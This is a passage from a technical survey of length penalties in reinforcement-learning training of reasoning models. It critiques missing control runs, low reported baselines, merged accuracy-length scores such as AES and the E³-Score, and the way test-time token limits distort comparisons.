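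Two runs with the same number of steps can take different amounts of computing time. Wu and colleagues report that, for the 1.5B model, a step took about 5.5 minutes with ordinary GRPO and 2.7 minutes with DOT and the 4,000 cap. Because its responses are shorter, the DOT run could take about twice as many steps in the same time. That may matter to a developer with a fixed budget, but comparing the runs after equal steps measures the penalty's effect on accuracy more cleanly.

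### An ablation without the simplest control

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested several combinations of reward terms on one model. Their method divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens, measures how much each step raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and rewards the steps that raise it. If a correct response is longer than the median correct response in its group, the method also penalizes its length and puts most of the penalty on the steps that helped least.

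The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged over six tests in mathematics, science and coding. "Outcome" is the reward for a correct final answer, and "step" is the reward for progress within the reasoning.

| Reward | Length penalty | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Outcome | On the whole response | 42.6% | 5,146 |
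| Step | None | 40.9% | 5,205 |
| Outcome + step | None | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Outcome + step | Fixed amount per step | 42.7% | 2,930 |
| Outcome + step | Spread evenly over the steps | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Outcome + step | Mostly on unhelpful steps | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The second row shows 48% fewer tokens and slightly higher accuracy, but the table can't show whether the length penalty succeeded because it has no row for the outcome reward alone. The penalty would have lowered accuracy by more than two points if that run had scored 45%, and not at all if it had scored 42%. The paper's training curves include a run with ordinary GRPO, whose responses settled at around 5,500 tokens, but the curves are not a substitute for scores on the six tests.

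For the last three rows, the run with both rewards and no penalty can serve as the control. Li and colleagues' full method beats it by 0.8 points with 34% fewer tokens. The model had already gained 3.4 of its 4.2 points over the starting model before they added the penalty. The fixed penalty per step scores 0.4 points above the starting model with 71% fewer tokens, which many papers would report as a large saving with no loss of accuracy, but it is three points below the control. On AIME 2024 it is 7.3 points below the control, at 25.2% compared with 32.5%.

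On a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the same paper does report a run with only the correctness reward. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 75.9% to 77.4% in this control run. Li and colleagues also retrained the model with Laser-DE, one of the length rewards from Liu, Zhou and colleagues' *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*. That version scored 76.8%, 0.9 points above the starting model and 0.6 below the control. Their own method scored 77.6%, about level with the control, and used 38% fewer tokens. Such small accuracy differences may be sampling noise, but the token saving is large enough to make the method look useful.

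### DLER and the choice of optimiser

A new method may beat an old length penalty because of a better optimiser (the procedure that turns rewards into changes to the model) rather than a better reward. Liu and colleagues tested this with DLER ("Doing Length Penalty Right"), a training recipe that makes three changes to the GRPO optimiser and whose only length penalty is truncation at 4,000 tokens.

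GRPO normalises advantages by dividing them by the group's standard deviation. Truncation produces many groups in which only one or two responses earn a reward, and this division makes those responses' advantages very large. If one response out of 16 earns a reward of 1, its advantage is +3.87, compared with +1.00 for a rewarded response in a group where half succeed. DLER still subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 questions. The two advantages are 0.94 and 0.50 before division, and dividing both by the same number keeps the first less than twice the second. In a test on the 7B model, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with GRPO's normalisation. With DLER's, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher at a similar length.

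GRPO clips updates to limit how far they can change the probability of each token. With the usual setting, a token stops contributing once the update has made it 20% more likely. Liu and colleagues found that the clipped tokens were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. They raised the upper limit to 28% so that the model would keep exploring different approaches.

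At the start of training, nearly half of the questions had no rewarded response among the 16 sampled, mainly because of truncation. Later, all 16 responses earned the reward for nearly 40% of questions. DLER discards both kinds of question and draws new ones until the batch is full. Without this filtering, responses stayed at around 2,000 tokens even though the model was allowed 4,000.

With all three changes, the 7B model's average response across five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Accuracy rose on every test, though only from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024. The 1.5B model gained 4.6 points on AIME.

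Liu and colleagues then kept the DLER recipe fixed and changed the penalty. They trained the 7B model with truncation, a cosine penalty, L1-Max and Laser, and tested it on MATH, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. Every point on the accuracy-token frontier came from a model trained with the DLER recipe. The model trained with Laser and the recipe was more accurate than the two original Laser models, and its responses were of similar or shorter length. Changing the penalty only moved the model along the frontier, trading accuracy against length.

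The DLER experiment is good evidence that the optimiser can matter more than the penalty's formula. When a paper introduces a new penalty together with different normalisation, clipping or sampling, comparing it with older methods can't show that the penalty is better. The researchers would also have to train the old penalty with the new optimiser. But the DLER experiment covers only one 7B model and three mathematics tests, with a few penalties at a few settings. A penalty could still improve the trade-off between accuracy and token use on a stronger model, on coding problems or in long tasks that use tools.

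The experiment also doesn't establish that truncation is harmless. Liu and colleagues replaced it with other penalties, but they report no run of the recipe without a length penalty. Better normalisation and clipping might have raised accuracy more if the model could have written longer responses. Truncation may have hurt a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5% with a target of 6,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data, which may be too easy for a model of this quality. A run on the same data without a length penalty would have tested that explanation. They recovered the loss by taking the largest weight changes from training, scaling them down and adding them to the original model, which then scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens.

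Other groups' measurements of the released 7B DLER model are less favourable. Wu and colleagues got 50.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.1% for the starting model in the same set-up, which is a clear loss where the published results show a tiny gain. It is unclear why their DLER score is five points below the published one.

DLER's claim about parallel responses relies on an even more uneven comparison. The abstract reports 28% higher accuracy at lower latency than the starting model, but this compares pass@256 for the trained 7B model (83.3%, in 85 seconds) with a single response from the starting model (55.4%, in 93 seconds). Only one of the 256 responses has to be correct, and at the trained model's average length on AIME, they take about 62 times as many tokens as the single response. With 16 responses each, the starting model scores 83.3% and the trained model 75.2%, although the trained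 model is much faster.

### APR: no control run and a low starting score

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, penalise only the text that follows the first appearance of the final answer in the reasoning. A program looks for the first sentence that states this answer, and the reward for a response is

R = correct × (1 − β × number of reasoning tokens after that sentence).

With β = 0.0002, the value for the 1.5B model, a correct response that continues for another 1,400 tokens gets a reward of 0.72. The penalty should reduce accuracy very little, since the model rarely changes its first answer. On MATH-500, the first and final answers agreed in 95.8% of responses.

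The paper reports that, averaged over five mathematics tests, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points (16.3% relative to its starting score) and its responses became 52.8% shorter. The 7B model's accuracy rose by 6.4 points (11.5%) and its responses became 56.7% shorter. The paper reports no run with β = 0, so it is impossible to tell how much of these gains comes from the penalty.

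The optimiser probably accounts for a good deal of the result. Chang and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has a higher clipping limit and filters out questions whose responses are all correct or all wrong. DAPO also applies a mild penalty to responses close to the length cap. In their tests with the same anchor-based penalty, ordinary GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO reached in 50. Their results table includes the released 1.5B DLER model, which was trained with only a truncation penalty. Its average accuracy is 2.9 points higher than APR's, and it uses about 60 more tokens per response.

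The comparison has another weakness, because the starting model's own score is unusually low. Four of the papers in this section tested the same two starting models on AIME 2024:

| Paper | Token limit in the test | 1.5B starting model | 7B starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (DLER) | about 32,000 | 29.8% | 55.4% |
| Wu and colleagues (DOT) | 32,768 | 30.0% | 55.1% |
| Li and colleagues (stepwise penalty) | 32,768 | 26.7% | 52.3% |
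| Chang and colleagues (APR) | 8,192 | 19.2% | 37.7% |

In Chang and colleagues' test, 351 of the 1.5B model's 480 responses hit the 8,192-token limit before the reasoning ended. The APR models scored 29.0% and 44.0% under the same limit. The comparison is fair for a user who has to stop at that limit. For anyone else, the 1.5B model's gain of nearly ten points roughly disappears, and the 7B model seems to have lost about 11. A higher limit would also help the APR models a little, but probably not by that much, since their responses are short.

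### Starting scores that are too low

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including some that reported gains from random rewards or from a single training example. They compared the score each paper reported for its starting model with the score in the model's official release or in a standardised evaluation by another group. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was much too low. In quite a few, the trained model scored below what the starting model achieves in a proper test.

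They suggest several causes, including unsuitable sampling temperatures, short token limits, badly chosen prompts and failures to extract correct answers. If training mainly teaches a model to work around these problems, the reported gain is weak evidence that its reasoning improved.

The best-known of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards, 21.4 with random ones and 16.4 with a format reward. It reported a starting accuracy of about 49%, but the standardised evaluation gave 64.3%. Measured from the higher figure, the gains are about 13.5, 6 and 1 points.

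A reader objected in the comments that this subtraction mixes two test set-ups. The better set-up might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores, which would leave the gains as large as before. The reader also thought 49% was plausible, because Qwen's own report gives only 55.4%. The three replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test rather than MATH-500, on which other papers also found about 64%. They agreed that testing every model in the same set-up would be better, but as far as they knew, nobody had released the trained models. Their main, narrower point was that if different test settings can raise accuracy as much as training does, the training may not have improved reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers' evidence was insufficient, not that their claims were probably wrong.

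That conclusion seems right. The reduced gains above are not reliable estimates, because nobody knows how the trained models would score in the better set-up. But a flat 15-point rise for every model is unlikely if formatting was part of the problem, because a trained model that has already learned the format has less to gain from the better set-up. The essay also compares some trained models' scores, obtained without worked examples in the prompt, with official scores obtained with them. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training should at least beat an improvement as easy as adding examples.

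Comparing the penalised run with a control run that has no length penalty gives some protection against this problem. Both runs teach the model the test's format, so most of the resulting gain cancels out. The effect of a short token limit doesn't cancel in the same way. The control run usually produces longer responses, so the limit cuts off more of them and makes the penalty look better than it is.

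## Scores that merge accuracy and length

Even a good control run gives two numbers, the change in accuracy and the change in length. A paper that tests several methods on several models and benchmarks can have more than a hundred such pairs, so some researchers merge each pair into one score. Zhu and Li list more than a dozen measures of reasoning performance and efficiency and found no agreed standard. A merged score makes ranking easy, but it can go up while accuracy goes down. The formula determines how far accuracy can fall before the score falls too.

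Suppose a model has 60% accuracy and uses an average of 10,000 tokens. After training with a length penalty, its accuracy is 54% and its average is 4,000 tokens.

### Three formulas and one case

The simplest of these scores is accuracy squared over tokens. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Plan and Budget*, proposed it under the name ℰ³:

ℰ³ = A × (A/T) = A²/T,

where A is average accuracy and T is the average number of tokens. Earlier work had used accuracy per token, A/T, which can reward very short answers that are often wrong. The extra A is there to give correctness more weight. In the invented case, with accuracy in percent, the score goes from 60²/10,000 = 0.36 to 54²/4,000 = 0.73, so it roughly doubles.

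Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, introduced the Accuracy-Efficiency Score (AES) to evaluate their own method of shortening solutions. It compares a model with a baseline, which is usually the starting model. If s is the share of tokens saved and g is the relative change in accuracy, then

AES = α·s + β·|g| if accuracy rises or stays the same,

AES = α·s − γ·|g| if accuracy falls.

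The default weights are α = 1, β = 3 and γ = 5, so a loss in accuracy counts more than an equal gain. The baseline scores 0. In the invented case, s = 6,000/10,000 = 0.6 and g = −6/60 = −0.1, so the AES is 0.6 − 5 × 0.1 = +0.1.

The E³-Score has almost the same name as ℰ³ but a different formula. It comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiReason-Bench*, and combines two ratios:

r_acc = [A/(1 − A)] / [A₀/(1 − A₀)] and r_tok = T₀/T,

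where A₀ and T₀ belong to the baseline. A/(1 − A) is the odds of a correct answer, that is, the number of right answers for every wrong one. The score is a weighted harmonic mean of the two ratios, with the baseline's accuracy as the weight w:

E³-Score = 1 / (w/r_acc + (1 − w)/r_tok), with w = A₀.

A score of 1 means no change. In the invented case, the odds fall from 60/40 = 1.5 to 54/46 = 1.17, so r_acc is 0.783. The token ratio is 10,000/4,000 = 2.5, so the score is 1/(0.6/0.783 + 0.4/2.5) = 1/0.927 = 1.08.

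The trained model does better on all three scores, although it gets six more questions in every hundred wrong. A company with millions of routine questions to answer might consider it an improvement, but someone who needs the answers to be right probably would not.

### The price of a percentage point

Each score sets a price for accuracy in tokens. To find the price, keep the score equal to the baseline's and solve for accuracy. For accuracy squared over tokens, A²/T = A₀²/T₀ gives

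A = A₀ × √(T/T₀).

With 40% of the tokens, the break-even accuracy is 60 × √0.4 = 37.9%, so the model could lose 22 points before its score fell below the original. For the six-point loss to cancel the token saving, the formula would have to raise accuracy to nearly the ninth power instead of squaring it.

The AES breaks even when s = 5 × |g|, so saving 5% of the tokens offsets losing 1% of the correct answers. A 60% saving offsets a 12% loss, such as a drop in accuracy from 60% to 52.8%. Since a model can't save more than 100% of its tokens, losing over 20% of the correct answers always gives a negative AES. With accuracy squared over tokens, a large enough saving can offset any loss that leaves some correct answers.

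The table shows what share of its tokens a model must save to offset a loss of one percentage point.

| Baseline accuracy | A²/T | AES | E³-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.6% | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 5.6% | no saving is enough |

A²/T and the AES both depend on the relative loss in accuracy. One point is a smaller share of 90 than of 30, so a lost point counts least against a strong model. The E³-Score reverses this and is most lenient toward a weak model.

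These trade-offs between accuracy and length depend on weights that the researchers chose. With γ = 7 instead of 5, the invented case would have an AES of −0.1. Huang and colleagues criticise the AES for its hand-picked weights and for being discontinuous. Their criticism of the weights is fair, but when accuracy goes from a small gain to a small loss, only the slope of the AES changes, and the score itself doesn't jump.

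The E³-Score has a hand-picked setting too. Its general form is

(w·r_acc^ρ + (1 − w)·r_tok^ρ)^(1/ρ),

and the harmonic mean is the case ρ = −1. Huang and colleagues chose this value because at 0 or 1 a large token saving can too easily make up for a loss of accuracy. They also prove a limit on how much the choice of ρ can change the score, but the limit is loosest when the two ratios are far apart, as they are when a large saving comes with a large loss. In the invented case, ρ = 1 gives 1.47 and ρ = −2 gives 0.98, so a different ρ can turn the improvement into a deterioration.

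### Strong and weak baselines

A result from EffiReason-Bench shows how steep the E³-Score's price becomes near the top of the scale. Chain-of-Draft is a prompt that asks the model to write only a very short draft of each reasoning step. On GSM8K, it cut the responses of Qwen2.5-7B from 293 tokens to 46, and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 64.8%. The odds of a correct answer dropped from 9.64 to 1.84, so

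E³-Score = 1 / (0.906/0.191 + 0.094/6.37) = 1 / (4.74 + 0.01) = 0.21.

The score is so low partly because odds change quickly near 100%. Here they fell by 81% while accuracy fell by 28%. The weight on accuracy also equals the baseline accuracy, 0.906, which leaves little weight for the token saving. Even if the responses had used no tokens, the score would still have been 0.21. From this baseline, no saving can offset a loss of more than about 0.9 points. The other two scores conflict on the same result. The AES is negative, at −0.58, but accuracy squared over tokens more than triples.

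Both effects reverse when the baseline is weak. On MATH-500, Chain-of-Draft reduced the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 13.0% to 2.8% and saved 65% of the tokens. The resulting E³-Score is 1.02, which indicates a slight improvement even though the model lost over three quarters of its correct answers.

The highest E³-Score in the whole benchmark, 2.22, also went to a method that reduced accuracy. On LogiQA, a multiple-choice logic test, Chain-of-Draft took the same LLaMA model from 14.3% to 8.6% with 77% fewer tokens. TokenSkip, which trains a model on solutions with the less important tokens removed, nearly doubled accuracy on that test to 27.2% and saved 43% of the tokens, yet it scored only 1.81. The 14.3% baseline is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the model was probably often failing to give readable answers, and a ratio to such a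 baseline means little.

This leniency matters for length penalties because small reasoning models have low accuracy on hard tests such as AIME. In *Think Right*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for correct answers, then repeated the training with a length reward added. They tested both versions on 90 AIME questions, averaging five runs with a 10,000-token limit. The control run, without the length reward, scored 44.4% with 7,900 tokens, and the version with the length reward scored 37.8% with 4,500. The scores below are calculated from these figures and the starting model's 27.6% with 9,200 tokens.

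| Length-rewarded version compared with | Change in accuracy | A²/T | AES | E³-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control run | −6.5 points | × 1.28 | −0.30 | 1.11 |
| Starting model | +10.2 points | × 3.8 | +1.62 | 1.90 |

Only the AES shows the loss of accuracy, and it does so only when the control run is the baseline. Even then, averaging over tests can hide the loss. Across AIME and three other tests, the length reward reduced average accuracy from 46.5% to 44.5% and average length from 6,100 tokens to 2,800, which gives a positive AES of +0.33 against the control run.

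### A score with a token threshold

OptimalThinkingBench, by Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), combines an easy set of questions, on which long reasoning is mostly wasted, with a hard set. The easy set has 1,327 questions that a language model wrote on 72 subjects, plus 133 problems from the two easiest levels of the MATH test. The researchers kept only the written questions that a model answered correctly in all eight attempts, to make sure they were easy and unambiguous. The hard set has 550 puzzles of 11 types, plus 60 problems from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The researchers chose puzzle types on which a very small model that reasons at length clearly beats a very large one that does not.

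On the easy set, they calculate the share of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than t thinking tokens. Zhu and Li describe an earlier measure of the same kind, hard-k concise accuracy, and a softer version in which the credit for a correct answer shrinks gradually once it exceeds the limit. The result depends heavily on t, so Aggarwal and colleagues average it over all thresholds from 0 to 1,000. This is the area under the curve of accuracy against t, or AUC. For a single response with n thinking tokens, the average comes to

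credit = correct × (1 − n/1,000), or 0 if n is 1,000 or more.

Below the threshold, a correct answer loses 0.01 points for every ten thinking tokens, so a correct answer after 250 thinking tokens scores 0.75.

On the hard set, the score is plain accuracy, H, with no deduction for length. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results, known as F1:

F1 = 2 × AUC × H / (AUC + H).

F1 is the harmonic mean of AUC and hard-set accuracy. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a model needs both to be high to score well. How much a change in accuracy affects F1 depends on which part is lower. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B answers 98.1% of the easy questions correctly but uses 1,588 thinking tokens on average, so its AUC is only 16.3. Its accuracy on the hard set is 47.7%, and its F1 is 24.3. With thinking switched off, its AUC is 95.8, its hard-set accuracy is 14.0% and its F1 is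 24.5. The two modes have almost the same F1, although the thinking mode solves more than three times as many hard problems. In that mode, a one-point rise in AUC would offset a loss of about seven points on the hard set.

Training with a length reward can raise F1 even when accuracy falls. L1 is a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to keep to a length given in the prompt. The L1 version of Qwen3-8B scored 34.6% on the hard set, 13.1 points below the original model, but its F1 was 4.2 points higher because it used 45% fewer thinking tokens on the easy set. The SB-DS method made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B about nine points less accurate on both sets, but F1 fell only from 24.5 to 24.3 because the model used 91% fewer thinking tokens on the easy set.

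The maximum threshold matters as much for this score as the weights do for the AES. *Think Right* reports an AUC of 80.1 for Qwen3-4B, while Aggarwal and colleagues report 20.6 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Qwen3-8B. *Think Right* doesn't give its maximum threshold, but most of its figures fit a value near 10,000 tokens. With that maximum, a correct answer after 900 thinking tokens earns 0.91, compared with 0.10 for a maximum of 1,000. The AUC is then much higher than hard-set accuracy, so F1 mostly follows the latter. When the length reward lowered hard-set accuracy from 37.1% to 29.6%, F1 fell from 50.4 to 42.6.

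### Ranking many models and methods

A²/T, the AES and the E³-Score all rank one method above another if it is both more accurate and shorter, whatever their weights. The weights matter when a method gives up accuracy to save tokens, because somebody then has to decide how much accuracy to trade for a given saving. A formula makes that decision public and applies it equally to every method, whereas a phrase such as "little loss of accuracy" leaves it vague. A developer who would give up 1% of the correct answers to save 5% of the tokens can use the AES to choose among hundreds of checkpoints automatically.

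A single score also makes it easier to compare many models. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 33. OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1, at 71.1, followed by the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B at 68.3. These two came first because the score favours models without a very low result on either set. o3 had an AUC of 78.6 and scored 65.0% on the hard set, while GPT-OSS-120B had an AUC of 83.3 and scored 57.9%. Apart from the two GPT-OSS models, every open-weight model had an F1 below 50. All 33 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

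They also tested five methods of shortening reasoning, in six combinations of method and model. F1 fell in only two of the six, but accuracy on the hard set fell in all except AdaptThink, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip thinking. AdaptThink raised F1 from 24.5 to 38.3 and hard-set accuracy by 1.8 points, while easy-set accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The researchers downloaded the models instead of training them, so the comparison has no control runs.

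Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink, which requires no training, also worked well. It reduced thinking tokens on the easy set by 23% without changing accuracy there, and lowered accuracy on the hard set by 1.1 points. The average F1 rose from 26.3 to 34.0, a bigger gain than L1 achieved with Qwen3-8B. A method that requires training should do better than this prompt.

EffiReason-Bench compares six methods and a baseline of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four tests. Huang and colleagues found no method that was best on every model and test. One average score per method would hide how much the same method can help in one setting and hurt in another. On MATH-500, TokenSkip raised LLaMA-8B's accuracy from 33.2% to 46.0% with about half the tokens but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 75.0% to 40.8%. Chain-of-Draft raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from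 80.0% to 82.5% on CommonsenseQA with 97% fewer tokens but lowered it from 75.0% to 14.8% on MATH-500.

Of the methods tested in EffiReason-Bench, O1-Pruner is the most like the length penalties in other papers, because it rewards solutions that are correct and short. It raised the accuracy of LLaMA-1B on all four tests but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 90.6% to 79.2%. In Luo and colleagues' own experiments, O1-Pruner raised accuracy on every test, but they trained models that already reasoned at length. The models in EffiReason-Bench are ordinary chat models whose responses average a few hundred tokens, so the benchmark's results may not carry over to reasoning models that use ten thousand.

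### Recovering the loss

A score by itself can't show whether accuracy fell. From a baseline of 60% at 10,000 tokens, an AES of +0.1 could mean 60% at 9,000 tokens, 54% at 4,000 or 50% at about 670. If the paper also gives the token counts, a reader can work backwards. With the default α = 1, an AES below the share of tokens saved means that accuracy fell, and

relative loss = (share of tokens saved − AES) / γ.

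In the invented case this is (0.6 − 0.1)/5 = 0.1, and a tenth of 60% is six points. For accuracy squared over tokens, A = √(score × T) = √(0.729 × 4,000) = 54%. The E³-Score requires the baseline's accuracy as well, because it sets the weight:

r_acc = w / (1/score − (1 − w)/r_tok).

This gives 0.6/(0.927 − 0.16) = 0.783. Multiplying by the baseline odds of 1.5 gives odds of 1.17, or 54%.

F1 is harder to separate into accuracy and length. Readers can calculate accuracy on the hard set from F1 and the AUC, but the AUC itself combines accuracy with length, so they can't tell how much accuracy was lost on easy questions unless the paper reports that accuracy separately.

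Working backwards also assumes that the researchers calculated the score correctly. In the main results table of *O1-Pruner*, a prompt asking Marco-o1 to solve problems quickly lowers its GSM8K accuracy from 89.2% to 81.7% and its length from 530 tokens to 447. The formula gives 0.157 − 5 × 0.084 = −0.26, but the table has +0.41, which comes from adding three times the accuracy loss instead of subtracting five times that loss. The same mistake fits all ten single-test results in the table where accuracy fell. It puts the harmful prompt's score close to O1-Pruner's +0.43 on GSM8K. O1-Pruner's own scores are unaffected because it lost accuracy on none of the tests. Readers can detect the mistake only because Luo and colleagues printed accuracy and length next to each score.

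A paper that uses a merged score should report the accuracy and average tokens of both the trained model and the baseline, separately for each test. It should also state whether the baseline is the starting model or a control run, and give the weights, exponent or maximum threshold in the formula. For OptimalThinkingBench, it should report accuracy on the easy and hard sets alongside the AUC and F1.

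## The token limit at test time

Accuracy and average length both depend on the token limit that evaluators set. Generation stops when a response reaches the limit, and the response counts as wrong if it doesn't yet contain an answer. A low limit cuts off fewer of the trained model's responses, which are shorter, than of the original model's. The trained model can therefore appear more accurate even if it would be less accurate with a higher limit.

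### Finished and cut-off responses

Every response either finishes before the limit or hits it. Accuracy at a limit of b tokens is therefore

accuracy(b) = c·f + (1 − c)·u,

where c is the completion rate (the share of responses that finish), f is the conditional accuracy (the share of finished responses that are correct) and u is the share of cut-off responses that are correct. All three depend on b.

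Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured these quantities for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. With thinking mode on and a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the cut-off responses, 31.8% were correct, so

accuracy(512) = 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%.

With thinking mode off, the same model scored 93.1% at the same limit, because almost all of its responses finished. Thinking mode caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens. Nie and colleagues call the shortfall the coupling tax because the reasoning and the answer share one limit, so long reasoning can leave no room for the answer.

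A cut-off response can still be correct because Nie and colleagues' answer extractor takes the last number in the text if it finds no marked answer. If every cut-off response counted as wrong, u would be 0 and accuracy would be c·f, or 37.0%, which is almost 20 points lower. They counted a response as finished only if it used less than 95% of the limit. If they had counted every response that stopped before the limit, the completion rate would have been 41.3%.

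Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a one-person book of measurements, tested the same model on the same questions with thinking mode off:

| Token limit | Accuracy | Responses that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.3% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

With a limit of 256 tokens, 40.8% of the responses finished but 51.6% were correct, so at least 18% of the cut-off responses must have counted as correct.

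Nie and colleagues' result for the same model, mode and limit was 87.5%, and only 11.2% of their responses hit the limit. The prompt probably explains the difference. With a limit of 512, Verma's responses averaged 286 tokens and Nie and colleagues' averaged 152. The same limit can cut off few responses with one prompt and many with another, so readers can't judge its effect on the score from the limit alone.

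### How a low limit hides a loss

Suppose a research group trains a long-reasoning model with a length penalty to shorten its responses, then tests the original and the trained model at two token limits. Responses cut off by the limit count as wrong.

| Token limit | Model | Finished | Correct among finished | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Long-reasoning | 60% | 85% | 51% |
| 8,000 | Shortened | 98% | 60% | 59% |
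| 32,000 | Long-reasoning | 98% | 78% | 76% |
| 32,000 | Shortened | 99% | 61% | 60% |

At 32,000 tokens, the shortened model is 16 points less accurate. At 8,000 tokens, it appears to be 8 points more accurate.

The long-reasoning model's conditional accuracy drops from 85% to 78% at the higher limit because harder questions tend to need longer responses. The 38% of responses that finish between the two limits are correct only 67% of the time ((76.4 − 51)/38 = 0.67). Multiplying the new completion rate by the old conditional accuracy would therefore overestimate accuracy at 32,000 tokens, giving 83% instead of 76.4%.

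A reader who knows the completion rates can work out how much a higher limit could change the result. Finished responses stay as they are, and each cut-off response may turn out right or wrong. Accuracy at any higher limit therefore lies between

accuracy(b) and accuracy(b) + (1 − c),

apart from sampling noise. From the test at 8,000 tokens, the range is 51% to 91% for the long-reasoning model and 59% to 61% for the shortened one. These ranges overlap, so the test can't show which model is more accurate without the limit. At 32,000 tokens, the ranges are 76% to 78% and 60% to 61%, which settles the question.

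When many responses are cut off at the token limit, raising the limit rarely makes nearly all of them correct. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones in nearly all the models tested, even at lengths well below the limit. Many cut-off responses would therefore have been wrong anyway. In the APR test, nearly three quarters of the 1.5B starting model's responses hit the limit, but its score was only about 8 to 11 points higher in tests with a limit four times as high.

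Some responses may never finish. Nohara and colleagues retested their 1.5B models with a limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, and nearly as many responses hit the higher limit. Accuracy still peaked at an intermediate length, so the limit was not why their longest-reasoning models did worse.

A low limit also makes the token saving look smaller, because the long-reasoning model never generates the tokens beyond it. Nie and colleagues' results on MATH-500 show both effects. Here the short responses come from switching thinking mode off, not from a length penalty:

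| Token limit | Thinking off: accuracy | Tokens | Thinking on: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 68.4% | 585 | 54.8% | 1,706 |
| 4,096 | 68.6% | 684 | 71.0% | 2,567 |

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, switching thinking off seems to raise accuracy by 13.6 points and save 66% of the tokens. At 4,096, it lowers accuracy by 2.4 points and saves 73%. That drop could be noise, since Nie and colleagues saw differences of about five points when they repeated tests on other hardware. But 4,096 tokens is still a low limit for this model. In a related run, 55% of the reasoning attempts on the harder questions reached it, so thinking mode would probably have a larger advantage at a higher limit.

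Larger models may need a still higher limit. Even on GSM8K, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model limited to 4,096 tokens scored 87.5% with thinking on and 98.0% with it off.

### Leaving cut-off responses out

Some evaluators leave out cut-off responses and report conditional accuracy, the share of the remaining responses that are correct. This can rise while the number of correct answers falls. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) tested word limits on responses to AIME 2024 questions. Without a limit, 73.2% were correct. A limit of 12,000 words excluded 29.9% of the responses, and 80.6% of the rest were correct. If the excluded responses count as wrong, accuracy is 0.701 × 80.6% = 56.5%, so the apparent gain of 7 points becomes a loss of 17.

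Whether responses that hit the limit are counted as wrong or left out can change accuracy a lot, even when there are few of them overall. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 on binary addition problems with reasoning on. Depending on how the problems were written, 3% to 25% of responses ran out of tokens, mostly on problems of intermediate size. The researchers counted these as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes.

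When a model trained with a length penalty is compared with the original, leaving out cut-off responses usually favours the original, because its score then covers only the questions it could finish within the limit. In the invented example at 8,000 tokens, the shortened model would seem to score 25 points lower than the original (60% against 85%), when the true loss is 16 points. Counting cut-off responses as wrong at least scores both models on the same questions.

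### Three rewards at five limits

In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that the best length penalty at one token limit can be the worst at another. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, using GRPO with eight responses per question. The target length was 4,000 tokens, though the model could generate up to 16,000 during training. They tested the model throughout training at limits of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, on five mathematics tests and LiveCodeBench.

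They compared truncation with two other rewards:

- Laser: 1 for a correct response, plus a bonus of α if it is shorter than the target;
- a reward from Kimi k1.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI: 1 + α(0.5 − x) for a correct response, and α(0.5 − x) or 0, whichever is lower, for a wrong one.

In the Kimi-style reward, x is 0 for the shortest response in the group and 1 for the longest. These experiments use α = 0.4, so a wrong response that is the longest in its group gets −0.2.

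The Kimi-style reward gives shorter responses a higher reward even when all of them are within the target. For example, if every response in a group is correct and their lengths range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, truncation gives each response 1 and Laser gives each 1.4, so neither has any effect on the model. The Kimi-style reward gives 1.2 to the shortest and 0.8 to the longest.

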